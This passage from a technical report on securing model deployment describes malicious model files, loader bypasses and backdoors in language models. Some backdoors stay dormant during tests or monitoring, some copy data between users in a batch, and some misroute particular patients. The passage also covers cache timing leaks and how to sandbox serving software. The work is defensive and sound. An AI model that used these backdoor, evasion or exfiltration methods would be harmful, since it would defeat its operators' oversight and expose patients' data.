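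Ali and Case also detect malicious models by running them, but they look for 195 known patterns of harmful behaviour. Their scanner raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models in the original collection and missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. In 23 of the 37, the malicious code ran but did nothing the scanner flagged as harmful. Another nine needed Windows or a package that wasn't installed, and the scanner caught five of these once the researchers installed the packages.

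A tool that judges a model by running it can detect only what the model does during the test. Malicious code might wait for a particular date or input, or stay inactive when it detects monitoring. MOAT has no defence against such evasion. Its researchers didn't test any, but they knew of no model files that tried it. A sandbox that keeps enforcing the list after the test would still stop the hidden code from opening a network connection.

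### Why opening a model can run code

Loading needs more care than inference because some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. The best-known example is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains a small program that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Some of the steps call functions named in the file. In an ordinary model file, those functions create arrays and fill them with weights. A malicious file can instead call a function that runs operating-system commands, with all the privileges of the program that opened the file. This happens before the model has received any input.

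Pickle remains common. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle model and 21% offered no other format. Repositories with pickle models had over 2.1 billion downloads a month, though most were from repositories that also offered a safer version.

Ali and Case describe an attack of this kind from March 2026. Someone uploaded what looked like a version of Qwen2, a language model, to Hugging Face. The weights should have taken up about 300 MB, but the file was 10.2 kB. Opening it connected the user's computer to a server and let whoever ran that server run commands on the computer. The repository had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the platform's scanners flagged it. A loading process with no network access could not have made the connection.

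That file was one of 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found among 105,000 on Hugging Face. The harmful code ran during loading in 22 of them. In the other 19, it ran only when a program used the loaded model, for example because loading had produced an object containing a harmful function. An owner who monitors only the loading step would miss these. Such an object can also carry the harmful code into any process that receives it.

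### Formats that hold only numbers

The simplest protection is a file format that contains no instructions, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. A safetensors file holds the model's weights, along with the name and size of each array. Loading it requires very few kinds of operation, and outside auditors have examined safetensors for security problems.

A safetensors file contains a model's weights but not its code. For a common design, the code comes from a library that the owner probably trusts already. A new design may need its own code, which people usually download from the same place as the weights. An attacker who can't hide instructions in the weights file can put them in that code instead.

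*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted about 45,000 repositories with custom model-loading code across five platforms. Hugging Face had 36,697 of them, or 1.74% of its repositories. The count relies on tags and file names, so it may include code that never runs. The researchers then kept only the Python files that a loading program could reach, which were 67,009 of 128,487.

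The low percentage suggests that most owners can refuse custom code and still have plenty of models to choose from. But it may understate the inconvenience, because new designs are the most likely to need such code. DeepSeek-R1, a prominent language model released in January 2025, included custom code. Almost two thirds of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code were for generating text.

### Loaders that restrict pickle

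Many existing models are available only as pickle files, so developers have also tried to make pickle safer. PyTorch's weights_only setting, on by default since version 2.6, limits a pickle file to a short list of functions for rebuilding arrays and simple values. It blocked all 84 malicious models in the PickleBall collection.

The setting also blocks harmless models that call anything else. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that the setting would block. Some libraries turn the setting off to avoid this. Flair, a library for analysing text, does so inside its own loading function, so its users lose the protection without changing anything.

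Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reduce these refusals by giving each library its own allowlist. PickleBall reads the library's source code and finds the definition of the model the user expects to load. It works out what kinds of object such a model can contain, then lists the functions needed to rebuild them. This takes about 14 seconds for a typical library. When the user opens a file, PickleBall blocks calls to any function that isn't on the list. If the file only refers to a forbidden function without calling it, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and stops the program only if something tries to use the placeholder.

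PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones (79.8%). PyTorch's setting loaded 157 (62.3%). PickleBall slowed loading by 2.6% on average. Its success varied greatly between libraries. It loaded all 76 models made with sentence_transformers, a text library, but only 15 of the 51 made with YOLOv11, an image-recognition library whose files refer to the same functions by inconsistent names. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall could analyse them.

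Even these tailored lists allow far more than the models use. For 12 of the 16 libraries, the harmless models called two functions between them, and the list allowed 61. Kellas and colleagues warn that an attacker might be able to combine permitted functions to do harm, though they knew of no such attack. PickleBall applies only to pickle files, so it can't restrict what a model does through other code during inference.

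### Keras safe mode

A model format can look like data and still run code. A modern Keras file, for example, describes the model's structure in JSON, a plain-text data format. The description lists the layers Keras should create, and one type, the Lambda layer, can contain Python code. A setting called safe mode blocks the loading of code stored this way, so it also rejects models whose Lambda layers are harmless.

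Keras's safe mode had several security flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025; presented at an IEEE security conference in 2026) describes a file that named an ordinary Python function where Keras expected a layer. Keras called the function, which allowed the file to run commands. Keras's developers responded by accepting functions only from a list of trusted modules, most of them part of Keras. The researchers then found that a Lambda layer could call a function inside Keras that switched safe mode off. They also found that Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting when loading files in an older format.

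The Keras developers fixed all three problems. Google's security team, which handled the reports, told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, because "models are code".

The same study reports three flaws in Skops, a library for sharing models made with scikit-learn, a toolkit for traditional machine learning. Skops also describes models in JSON, and it asks users to approve any unfamiliar type of object before loading. In two of the flaws, Skops checked one part of the description and acted on another, so a user could approve something harmless and load something else. The developers fixed these flaws too. The researchers uploaded two files to Hugging Face that exploited the flaws, and the site labelled both "Safe", although none of its scanners supported the Skops format.

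Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a format's risk depends on how much it can express. Even when the model's description is stored as text, a format that can describe almost any model needs a loader that can build almost anything, and each extra ability in the loader needs another check.

The name "safe mode" can make people less careful. The researchers showed loading scripts to 53 people who had loaded or shared models. With safe mode off, 44 worried that the file might run its own code, but only eight did with it on. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media, but the result is worrying because safe mode has at least three security holes. People who believe that a file can't run code have little reason to restrict the program that opens it.

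### Separating loading from inference

A loader may not block every attack, but the model's owner can limit what an attack could reach. The hospital should load the model in a separate process, pass on only the weights, and drop all loading privileges before the first letter arrives.

The loading process needs to read the model folder and hand over the weights. It doesn't need patient letters, a network connection or permission to start other programs. If the model file contains malicious code, that code runs in a process with nothing confidential to steal. The hospital shuts the process down when the weights are ready, but this stops the malicious code only if the process couldn't start another program or leave behind a file that something else will run.

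The loading process should hand over the weights as plain arrays and never as a finished model object. An object can bring harmful code with it, as in 19 of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models. The inference process uses model code that the hospital already trusts. It checks the name, size and number type of every array against what that code expects, and rejects anything extra.

Malicious code in the loading process could still change the weights before handing them over. For example, it could plant a backdoor that sends certain patients' letters to the wrong department. But whoever supplied the file could have put that backdoor in the weights already. Separating the loading process from the serving software limits the code to influencing the department codes, as a backdoor could, instead of giving it every privilege of the serving software.

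The inference process also has privileges that it needs only at the start, such as reading its libraries from disk. In 2020, Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues proposed changing which system calls a server may make once it has started up, because handling requests requires different calls. For instance, a server may need to launch other programs only during startup. It should then give up that ability, which would be very useful to a later intruder. *SYSPART* describes a way to apply such limits to servers whose source code isn't available. *FreePart* (Ahad, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes a related approach to data-processing software, dividing a program into isolated parts according to the frameworks it uses.

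The hospital must time the drop in privileges carefully because the framework delays part of its setup, a problem MOAT also had to work around. If the hospital drops the privileges too soon, the framework may fail on the first real letter because it can no longer open a file it needs. To avoid this, the hospital can run a made-up letter through the model so that the framework finishes its setup, then drop the privileges and send a second made-up letter to check that everything still works. A few test letters may not exercise every part of the program, so the hospital should also watch for refused actions during the first days of use.

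Some models won't work under this arrangement. Two of the speech models in PickleBall's tests opened another pickle file during inference. The hospital would have to move that step into the loading process or choose a different model.

Converting the model once is often easier than running two processes at every start. The hospital can open the original file on an isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors and delete the original. The serving software then never has to open a pickle file. This also saves time with large models, because the weights don't have to be passed between processes whenever a server restarts. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB.

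Custom model code is harder to deal with because the hospital can't turn it into numbers. The code has to run in the inference process, where it can read every letter. The hospital could review the code line by line or write its own version, which is realistic for a few hundred lines. Otherwise, it should assume the inference process may be compromised from the start and sandbox the whole process before the code runs.

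## Restricting what the module can see

A referral letter contains much more than the hospital's module needs to choose a department. Besides the medical text, it has the patient's name, address, date of birth and patient number, the date of writing and the referring doctor's details. Removing any of these fields prevents the module from leaking it and an attacker from using it to trigger a backdoor. For example, a backdoor triggered by a particular name will never activate if the module doesn't receive names.

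*SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, notes that dropping a field protects it against later attacks on both the stored data and the model. To read a dropped field, an intruder in the serving software would have to break out of the sandbox and find it somewhere else.

### The independence property

Both benefits arise because the module's outputs can't distinguish two situations that give it identical inputs. Let v(s) be everything the module receives in situation s, and let r be random numbers that don't depend on s. The output is some function M(v(s), r). If v(s₁) = v(s₂), the output has the same probability distribution in both situations, however the module works inside. For example, two letters that differ only in the patient's name become identical once the hospital removes the name. A compromised module then can't misroute one of them because of who the patient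 is, or reveal the name through its choice of code.

"Everything the module receives" must include every file it can read, the clock, anything left in memory, and any other letters it processes at the same time. The property fails if the hospital leaves out any of these.

Removing a field protects less than it seems to, because two real letters seldom differ only in that field. If the hospital removes the patient's sex from a letter about a pregnancy, the module can still infer it. In information theory, the limit is I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;X), where Z is the removed field, X the remaining input, Y the output, and I the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The department code that the module outputs can't reveal more about the patient's sex than the rest of the letter does, but some letters reveal it completely. A backdoor that targets a certain patient could use similar clues,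 such as a rare disease and a particular doctor's surgery, instead of a name.

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how often such clues reveal the removed details. They deleted personal details from prompts or replaced them with vaguer ones, then used two other language models to infer the originals. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the models recovered 90.3% of names and 85.4% of occupations from the unaltered text. After the changes, they recovered no names but still got 8.0% of occupations. What people write about tends to reveal their jobs but seldom their names. Across four sets of prompts, the models recovered 3–8% of deleted details and 6–15% of those replaced with vaguer ones. Both models are old, so current ones might recover more.

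### Choosing what to send

The hospital can begin by removing whole fields. A small conventional program can cut off the letter's header, which holds most of the personal details. The medical text often repeats the patient's name, but the hospital already has the patient's details on record, so the program can search for the exact name and number and delete them. It will miss misspellings and the names of relatives. A language model would catch more of these, but it would have to read the whole letter, so the hospital would need to restrict it as carefully as the first model.

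The next step is to reduce the detail in the fields that remain. *SoK* points out that ordinary feature selection, which picks the most useful fields, leaves those fields in full detail. In a surgery with 8,000 patients whose ages are spread evenly over 80 years, about three in four will be the only patient with their date of birth, while about 100 will share each year of birth. Coarser values also leave less room for triggers. In Goldwasser's bank example, rounding loan amounts to the nearest thousand dollars would erase a signal hidden in the last digits. The hospital can also convert letters to plain text, which removes triggers hidden in fonts or invisible characters. This conversion can't remove a trigger made of ordinary medical words, because the module has to read those. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) applies the same idea to video systems that look for unusual events. An adjustable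 step reduces the information in each clip before it reaches the model, and the owner compares how well the model works at each setting with how much private information remains.

The module doesn't need any history either. If a compromised module could see a patient's past letters, it could reveal an old diagnosis that the current letter omits. If it could count its replies, it could behave well for the first 10,000 letters and misbehave afterwards. The serving software should therefore clear everything between letters, as Lampson required of a confined program.

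To match replies to letters, the forwarding program can keep its own list and give the module either no identifier or a new random number for each letter. Using a hash of the patient number, a fixed scrambled version of it, would be less safe. Anyone who knows which ordinary hash function was used could recover the patient number by trying all ten billion ten-digit numbers. A fixed identifier would also let a backdoor target one patient without the patient's name.

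A backdoor that can read the time can stay inactive until the tests are over. Leaving the time off the module's allowlist may not block access to it, because Linux programs can usually read the clock without a system call. Letters also contain dates, which the hospital can replace with intervals such as "three weeks ago".

If the module always returns the highest-scoring code, it needs no random numbers. The hospital can then rerun a sample of letters on a separate machine and investigate any code that changes. If the module made random choices, the hospital would struggle to tell tampering from chance. Exact repetition is still difficult because rounding can vary slightly with the other requests the processor is handling. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) notes that vLLM 0.26 lacks the routines that would make each reply depend only on its own request.

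### Other letters in the same batch

Graphics processors work most efficiently on many inputs at once, so serving software usually groups requests into a batch. Batching requests from people who don't trust one another breaches the principle of least common mechanism. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a mechanism shared by all users has to satisfy every one of them, which is presumably harder than satisfying a few.

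*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) shows how a malicious model can exploit this sharing. The attacker changes the model's architecture, meaning the operations it performs and their order. The altered model works normally until a request in a batch contains a trigger, and then it copies data between that request and someone else's. The attacker can receive another user's reply or replace it with one they chose. Both attacks work every time the trigger appears, even if the server has no flaws.

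Copying replies doesn't reveal the other user's prompt, so the researchers had the backdoor alter the model's internal calculations to make it repeat that prompt in its answer. They tested this on three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 text samples. When placed where it worked best in each model, the backdoor succeeded 88%, 100% and 99% of the time, compared with 5–8% for the unaltered models. Confidential hardware, which hides data from the machine's operator, may not prevent this, because the leak happens inside the model.

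An attacker can't choose who else is in the batch, which makes it hard to target a particular person. Küchler and colleagues think the main danger comes from third parties who convert or fine-tune a model and then publish their own copy.

They also built a check that an owner can run before using a model. It gives each user's input a numbered label and follows the labels through every operation. When an operation combines several values, the result inherits their labels. The check needs to store only the lowest and highest label for each value, because these differ exactly when more than one user's data influenced it. A model passes if every reply has only its own user's label.

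The researchers applied the check to 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved that 361 had no leaks of this kind and found leaks in 269. It could do neither for the other 1,050 because it requires array sizes that are fixed in advance and a rule for every operation in the model. The leaks appear to be accidental. They came from an operation that rounds numbers to save memory. Its scale is set from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's data slightly affects the rounding of another's. These leaks may be hard to exploit. Each proof covers only one set of input sizes, so a backdoor could stay hidden by activating at another size, and the owner should check every version in use. The check also does not cover timing.

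More simply, the hospital's module can process each letter alone, since one arrives only every 17 seconds on average. If letters were processed in batches, an altered model could let the sender of one letter choose the department for another patient. Processing requests one at a time would waste too much hardware at a busier service. That service could instead run the check and batch together only requests from users who trust one another.

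### Shared caches

Processing letters one at a time doesn't keep them separate if the serving software reuses work from earlier requests. A language model computes intermediate results for each token that depend only on the text up to that point. If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the software can reuse the stored results. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* calls this "almost a free lunch" because it doesn't change the output. But the reply arrives sooner, so its timing can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text.

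Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a random text of 5,000 tokens, and another sent a text whose first 95% was identical. The researchers repeated this 250 times and checked whether replies to the second text came faster than replies to entirely new text. They found that eight providers cached prompts and that seven of these shared a cache among all their customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them.

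Giving each account its own cache doesn't protect customers who unknowingly share an account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that connected directly. It did find sharing at all three providers when customers connected through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards their requests under its own account. Another customer's text was in the cache for every test request to Groq and for 4.8% of those to OpenAI. Customers who supplied their own provider key did not share a cache. Sun and Xiao have seen other relays merge their clients' identities in the same way.

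vLLM can separate users with a salt, a value that it mixes into the cache's index so that only requests with the same salt share results. The salt is optional, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. Weights & Biases' *Prefix caching* describes a hosted service that also caches automatically and offers the salt as a setting. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) proposes tying each cache entry to the user's authenticated identity, which would remove the need for anyone to remember the setting.

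Sun and Xiao showed that a cache shared by everyone still leaks information when the server disguises its faster replies, as other researchers have proposed. When the server skips some work, every request waiting in the queue moves forward, so an attacker can detect the saving from the timing of other requests. On a server running at up to half its capacity, one attempt was enough to tell whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache. The attacker's rate of correct detections exceeded the rate of false alarms by at least 98 percentage points. Random delays would hide the saving only if they averaged about ten times the time saved or more. Sun and Xiao also proved that any benefit a customer gets from other people's cached text leaks information, so sharing without leaks can benefit only the provider. They recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another.

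Heavy traffic makes simpler timing tests less reliable. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the timing gap between cached and uncached replies relative to their normal variation. This ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two extra programs kept a vLLM server busy. Abu Bakar doesn't claim that traffic is a defence, and a hospital's server may be quiet at night.

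Every prompt to the hospital's module starts with the same instructions, followed by a letter. A different salt for each letter would protect the letters, but vLLM adds the salt at the beginning, so the module would process the instructions again each time. *Governing the KV Cache* describes a version that adds the salt where the shared text ends. The module could then reuse its work on the instructions without reusing anything from a letter.

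### Private Compute Core

Some modules are useless without sensitive inputs. A program that captions speech has to receive the speech, so its owner can't protect the speaker by withholding the audio. The owner can still limit where the information goes next.

Google took this approach with Private Compute Core, which it introduced in Android 12. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (Marchiori, de Haas et al., 2022) describes it as an isolated part of the operating system for features that caption audio, recognise music playing nearby or suggest replies to messages. On Pixel phones, the package that contains these features has permission to record audio and to read text messages, contacts and the phone's location. It doesn't have permission to use the internet, and an allowlist limits which other packages it can exchange data with. Marchiori and colleagues consider its broad access generally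 safe because of these limits on sharing.

The features reach the internet only through a separate package, Private Compute Services, which has public source code and offers three routes:

- Phones can contribute to model training or usage statistics through a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only totals over many phones.
- They can look up an item in an online database without revealing which item they want.
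- They can download models that are the same for everyone.

The features can be closed source because the guarantees depend on the software around them. Android has to enforce the allowlist and the features' lack of internet permission, and the public code has to be sound and match what is on the phone. Users also have to trust whoever supplies their operating system updates, because an update can change the permissions.

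Information can leak even through a tightly restricted output. Android displays suggested replies on the keyboard without letting the keyboard app read them, but the app can find out how many there are. If the list shrinks as the user types, the app can use the changing count to guess what the suggestions contain. Android therefore stops filtering the list after a series of keystrokes. Encrypted replies from chatbots have leaked in a similar way. *From Models to Services* (2026) recounts a study by Weiss and colleagues in which each encrypted packet carried one token, so the packet's size revealed the token's length. A trained model reconstructed 29% of the replies from these lengths.

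The description of Private Compute Core comes from its designers and doesn't report any attempts to break it. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026), who also work at Google, reviewed public documents about four related products, including AICore, which runs the Gemini Nano model on Android phones. They rated each product from 0 to 3 on five kinds of privacy control. No product scored above 2 on any control, because a 3 requires evidence from tests. According to its documents, AICore keeps requests separate and doesn't retain them, but those promises don't cover what an app collects before it calls the model or what it does with the answer.

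The hospital's module has a much more limited output than these features, since it returns only a department code. If the hospital later wanted a written summary of each letter, removing names would matter far more for confidentiality. But removing them is worthwhile even when the module returns only codes, because a backdoor would then find it harder to single out one patient's letter and misroute it.

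### The cost in accuracy

Removing inputs can make a module worse at its job. Zhou and colleagues measured how much personal detail they could remove from a prompt before the model's answer got worse. They started with the version of each prompt that hid the most personal detail and restored details until the model's answer was good enough. For medical and legal questions with one right answer, the model had to answer correctly five times out of five. For open-ended prompts, another model compared the answer with the one the full prompt had produced.

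The table shows four of the nine models. The percentages don't add up to 100 because the researchers made some details vaguer instead of deleting or keeping them.

| Model | Deleted, open-ended prompts | Kept, open-ended prompts | Deleted, medical and legal questions | Kept, medical and legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 5.7% | 97.1% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 14.0% | 97.2% | 0.9% |
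| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 18.1% | 91.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 69.7% | 32.1% | 56.2% |

All of these models except the smallest could work without most of the details. A hospital that chooses a very small model to save on hardware may therefore have to show it more of each letter.

The figures are probably optimistic. The researchers kept only medical and legal questions that all nine models could answer reliably from the full text, which leaves out the hard cases. Their search also checked each shortened question against the right answer, which nobody has for a new letter. When the models had to predict which details they could do without, they usually kept too much, and almost always did on the medical questions.

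*Data Minimization at Inference Time* (2023) reports that when the fields are chosen separately for each person, a model can remain just as accurate even if some people disclose as little as 10% of their information. The hospital would do better to choose one set of fields for everyone, because the choice of fields then reveals nothing about the patient.

It can test that choice on past letters. If it runs 2,000 of them through the module with and without the date of birth, and none changes department, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of changes is below about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. That could still mean seven letters a day. The average may also hide harm to a small group. Without any indication of age, the module might send children to adult clinics, and the sample might include few children. Including only whether the patient is under 18 would prevent most of those mistakes without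 revealing the date of birth.

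## Isolating the process that runs the model

Removing patients' names from the letters does little good if the program that runs the model can open the patient database, because an intruder in that program could open it too. To prevent this, the hospital can run that program as a separate process (a running program with its own memory, which other programs normally can't read) and give it access only to what it needs.

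A backdoor in the weights would normally affect only the model's outputs. However, *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (Radway, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that those outputs can reach flaws in the serving software, so the process that runs the model needs to be isolated even when the model has no tools.

### What vLLM and llama.cpp leave to the operator

Radway and colleagues examined the August 2026 code of vLLM and llama.cpp, two popular programs for serving models, and found that neither sandboxes itself.

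Volunteers maintain llama.cpp, which contains about 354,000 lines of C++. Its *Security Policy* tells users always to run untrusted models in a container or virtual machine, because there is no reliable way to detect malicious ones. It says operators should not use the server at all if they can't isolate it or must connect it to an untrusted network. The maintainers don't count a bug that only crashes the server as a vulnerability. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, by the data security company Cyera, covers ten llama.cpp flaws that do count as vulnerabilities, five of which were still unpatched on June 1, 2026.

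vLLM has an optional API key, a password that other programs must supply with each request. According to vLLM's *Security*, the key protects only some of the server's functions. Anyone who can reach the server can still run the model by another route, pause it or cancel other people's requests. Until version 0.22.0, an attacker could also get past the key on the protected functions, as OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, records. vLLM's developers recommend putting a separate program in front of the server that forwards only approved kinds of request.

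The network is a larger gap, because when a model needs several machines, vLLM sends data between them unencrypted and accepts connections without checking who made them. The developers expect the operator to put the machines on an isolated network. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a setting that was supposed to restrict one of these communication services to a private address. The underlying PyTorch code ignored the setting and listened on all the machine's addresses, so an attacker elsewhere on the network could take control of the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* describes another way for an attacker to run code on a vLLM server, through an old engine that was already off by default. The developers decided not to fix it and advised users to secure their networks. An attacker could not reach either flaw over the network if the module had no network connection.

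Some of vLLM's other defaults are also permissive. When vLLM runs across several machines, it can copy all of the main program's environment variables to the others, except those the operator has excluded. These variables can include passwords for unrelated services. A fail-safe default would copy only the variables on an approved list. vLLM also keeps compiled code in a cache folder and later loads it without checking for tampering. An intruder who altered those files could regain control after a restart, so the hospital should empty the folder each time the server stops. More dangerous features, such as connecting the model to tools, are off by default.

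### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

Developers of other network software have long had to limit the damage from flaws they hadn't found yet. Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to remote machines. To check passwords, sign messages with the machine's secret key and open terminals, it needs the privileges of the superuser, an account that can override almost every other permission. Originally, the process with these privileges also read whatever strangers sent over the network, so one bug in the code that handled those messages could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

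*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting the program in two. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts an unprivileged child, which handles all the network traffic. The child runs under an otherwise unused account, and the only folder it can see is empty and read-only. When it needs something privileged, it sends the monitor a request through a socket, a two-way channel between processes. Each request starts with its length and a number that identifies its type.

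The monitor accepts only requests expected at the current stage of a login. At first, the child can request the numbers needed to agree on an encryption key and one signature. Next it can submit a user name to be checked, and only after that a password. If the child sends any other request, the monitor shuts down. The child never receives the machine's secret key, only signatures made with it.

After a successful login, the child needs the user's permissions, but an unprivileged process can't change its own account. So it hands its data to the monitor and exits, and the monitor starts a new child under the user's account. If the user needs a terminal, the monitor opens one and passes the open connection to the child, which never gains permission to open others.

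Including libraries, 8,391 of 25,980 lines of code (32%) still ran with high privileges. The monitor took up 900 lines. Provos and colleagues estimated that if bugs are spread evenly, two thirds of them could no longer give an attacker superuser privileges. They also examined five real flaws that would have given an attacker those privileges in the old design, three of them before the attacker had logged in. All five were in code that now ran without special privileges. One was in zlib, a compression library that OpenSSH's developers didn't write, and two were discovered only after the split was in place. The split slowed a typical login imperceptibly, from 0.775 to 0.777 seconds. OpenSSH has since made it mandatory.

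The child can still use up the machine's memory or open network connections. It could also attack the monitor with malformed requests, which is a good reason to keep the list of allowed requests short. The design also depends on the operating system having no exploitable flaw.

In the hospital, the forwarding program plays the role of OpenSSH's monitor. It has access to the network and the departments' queues, while the module has neither. This split is simpler than OpenSSH's because the module never needs to request anything. If the module returns anything other than one of the 16 codes, the forwarding program should stop it and alert someone, as OpenSSH's monitor shuts down after an invalid request.

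Many newer AI systems lack such a split. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four programs that run AI agents. In all four, the code that decides which files the agent may open has the same privileges as the code that processes untrusted input, so an attacker who takes over the input-processing code can bypass the file restrictions.

### Synacktiv's low-privilege server

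*Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server* (Senges, 2026) describes a complete setup at Synacktiv, a French security company. Its staff wanted help with translation, proofreading and code analysis without sending clients' data to an outside service. They chose gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI that anyone can download, and ran it with llama.cpp. The model has no tools and no access to stored documents, so it is close to an inference-only module.

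The server runs in a container, which gives a program its own view of the computer's files, accounts and network. The table shows what the main settings prevent once an attacker controls the server.

| Setting | What a compromised server can't do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Send data to an attacker or attack other machines | Hide data in its replies |
| Local socket | Take commands from elsewhere on the network | Read every request that arrives |
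| Unprivileged account | Change system files or control other users' programs | Attack the operating system through system calls |
| No new privileges | Gain rights by starting a program that runs as the superuser | Start ordinary programs in the container |
| Read-only weights | Plant a backdoor in the stored model | Change the copy in memory until the next restart |
| Allowlist of API routes | Offer users extra functions | Return anything through the permitted routes |
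| AppArmor profile | Open files outside its list, load code into the operating system or inspect other processes | Use everything on the list |

Most programs that answer requests need a network connection, but llama.cpp can use a socket that exists only as a file on the machine. Senges could therefore remove the container's network. Unlike the OpenSSH child, a compromised server would have no network connection to misuse. Ordinary file permissions also control who can connect to the socket.

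Users log in to the machine with SSH and then reach the socket through nginx, a widely used web server. Nginx accepts connections only from the same machine, so no port leading to the model is open to the company's network. It forwards the 11 kinds of request on an allowlist and refuses the rest. The allowlist mainly protects the server from its users. One of llama.cpp's functions used to show everyone's prompts, and an allowlist would have blocked it before anybody knew it was a problem.

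An ordinary account on the machine starts Synacktiv's container, and the server inside runs under a different account with even fewer privileges. Many containers run their program as the superuser, and in Docker's default mode that program would also be the superuser on the host machine if it escaped. An attacker who escaped from Synacktiv's container would have an account that owns almost nothing.

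AppArmor is a Linux feature that limits each program to a list of files and abilities, whatever its account would otherwise allow. It overlaps with the container's restrictions, so it can still block an action if the container is misconfigured. It also records each attempt it blocks, which is a useful warning because a model server does the same few things all day.

These settings protect the rest of the machine better than they protect the users' prompts. One server handles up to four people at once and keeps a separate cache for each, but a single process manages all the caches, so an intruder in that process could read them all. The intruder could also leave files in the socket's folder, which has to be writable. The hospital should make sure that other programs read nothing in that folder except the socket.

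Senges concedes that the setup isn't "100% bulletproof". The container shares the operating system's kernel with everything else on the machine, all the GPUs share a control device, and part of Nvidia's graphics software is closed source. Synacktiv also plans to add stored documents, tools and further training, each of which will raise new security questions. A virtual machine would probably have isolated the server better, but Synacktiv decided against one because it expected slower performance and more work to manage and upgrade, although Senges gives no measurements.

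### What each barrier shares with the host

The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles system calls from every process, so a flaw in it can let a program escape its container. Stronger barriers give the module less of the kernel to attack.

| Barrier | What the module shares with the host | What an attacker needs in order to escape |
|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | The kernel, through permitted calls only | A kernel flaw that a permitted call can reach |
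| Container | The kernel | A kernel flaw or a configuration mistake |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel | A flaw in gVisor, then usually one in the kernel |
| Small virtual machine | The software that runs virtual machines | A flaw in that software or in a virtual device |
| WebAssembly | The process that hosts it | A flaw in the compiler or in a function the host provides |

A system-call filter is a list of permitted calls that the kernel checks whenever a program makes a call. On Linux, the filter can check a call's number and its numerical arguments but can't read a file name, so it can forbid opening files altogether but can't permit one file and forbid another. For that, the hospital also needs a container or AppArmor. A program can also install a filter on itself, which protects against a later intruder but not against the program's author, who could leave the filter out.

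gVisor, developed at Google, puts a second, smaller kernel between the program and the real one. This second kernel is itself an ordinary program. It answers most system calls on its own and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. A small virtual machine, such as one run by Amazon's Firecracker, goes further by giving the module a complete kernel of its own. The processor's hardware keeps that kernel away from the host's memory.

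With WebAssembly, a compiler translates the program into a form in which every memory access stays inside a fixed region, and the program can call only the functions that its host provides. The program can run safely inside another program's process as long as the compiler is correct. Standard WebAssembly can address only 4 GB of memory, far too little for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights take up about 60 GB.

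Barriers that intercept system calls should barely slow inference because multiplying matrices requires no such calls, as the MOAT tests showed. WebAssembly, however, affects the speed of the calculations themselves. Mozilla's *Speeding up Firefox Local AI Runtime* reports that the WebAssembly version of the runtime wasn't as fast as Firefox's developers wanted, so they replaced it with native code, which runs directly on the processor.

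The hospital can tolerate a slower barrier than a busy service can. Its letters arrive about 17 seconds apart, so if a module needed two seconds per letter and a barrier doubled that to four, the module would still be idle most of the time. A virtual machine is therefore a sensible choice for the hospital, even though Synacktiv rejected one.

Extra barriers help most when they don't depend on the same software. If two barriers each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time. But a single kernel enforces Synacktiv's container, account restrictions and AppArmor profile, so one flaw in that kernel could defeat all three. A container inside a virtual machine comes closer to independence, because an attacker who breaks the inner kernel still has to escape from the virtual machine.

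Large services don't always put their strongest barrier around the model. In the typical arrangement that Radway and colleagues describe, programs written by the model run in gVisor or Firecracker, while vLLM, the software that serves the model, runs in an ordinary container with read-only weights, no outgoing connections and restricted system calls. They argue that the serving software deserves more attention because every such system needs it. It also handles every user's requests, whereas a program written by the model usually runs briefly for one user.

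### Dividing the framework with FreePart

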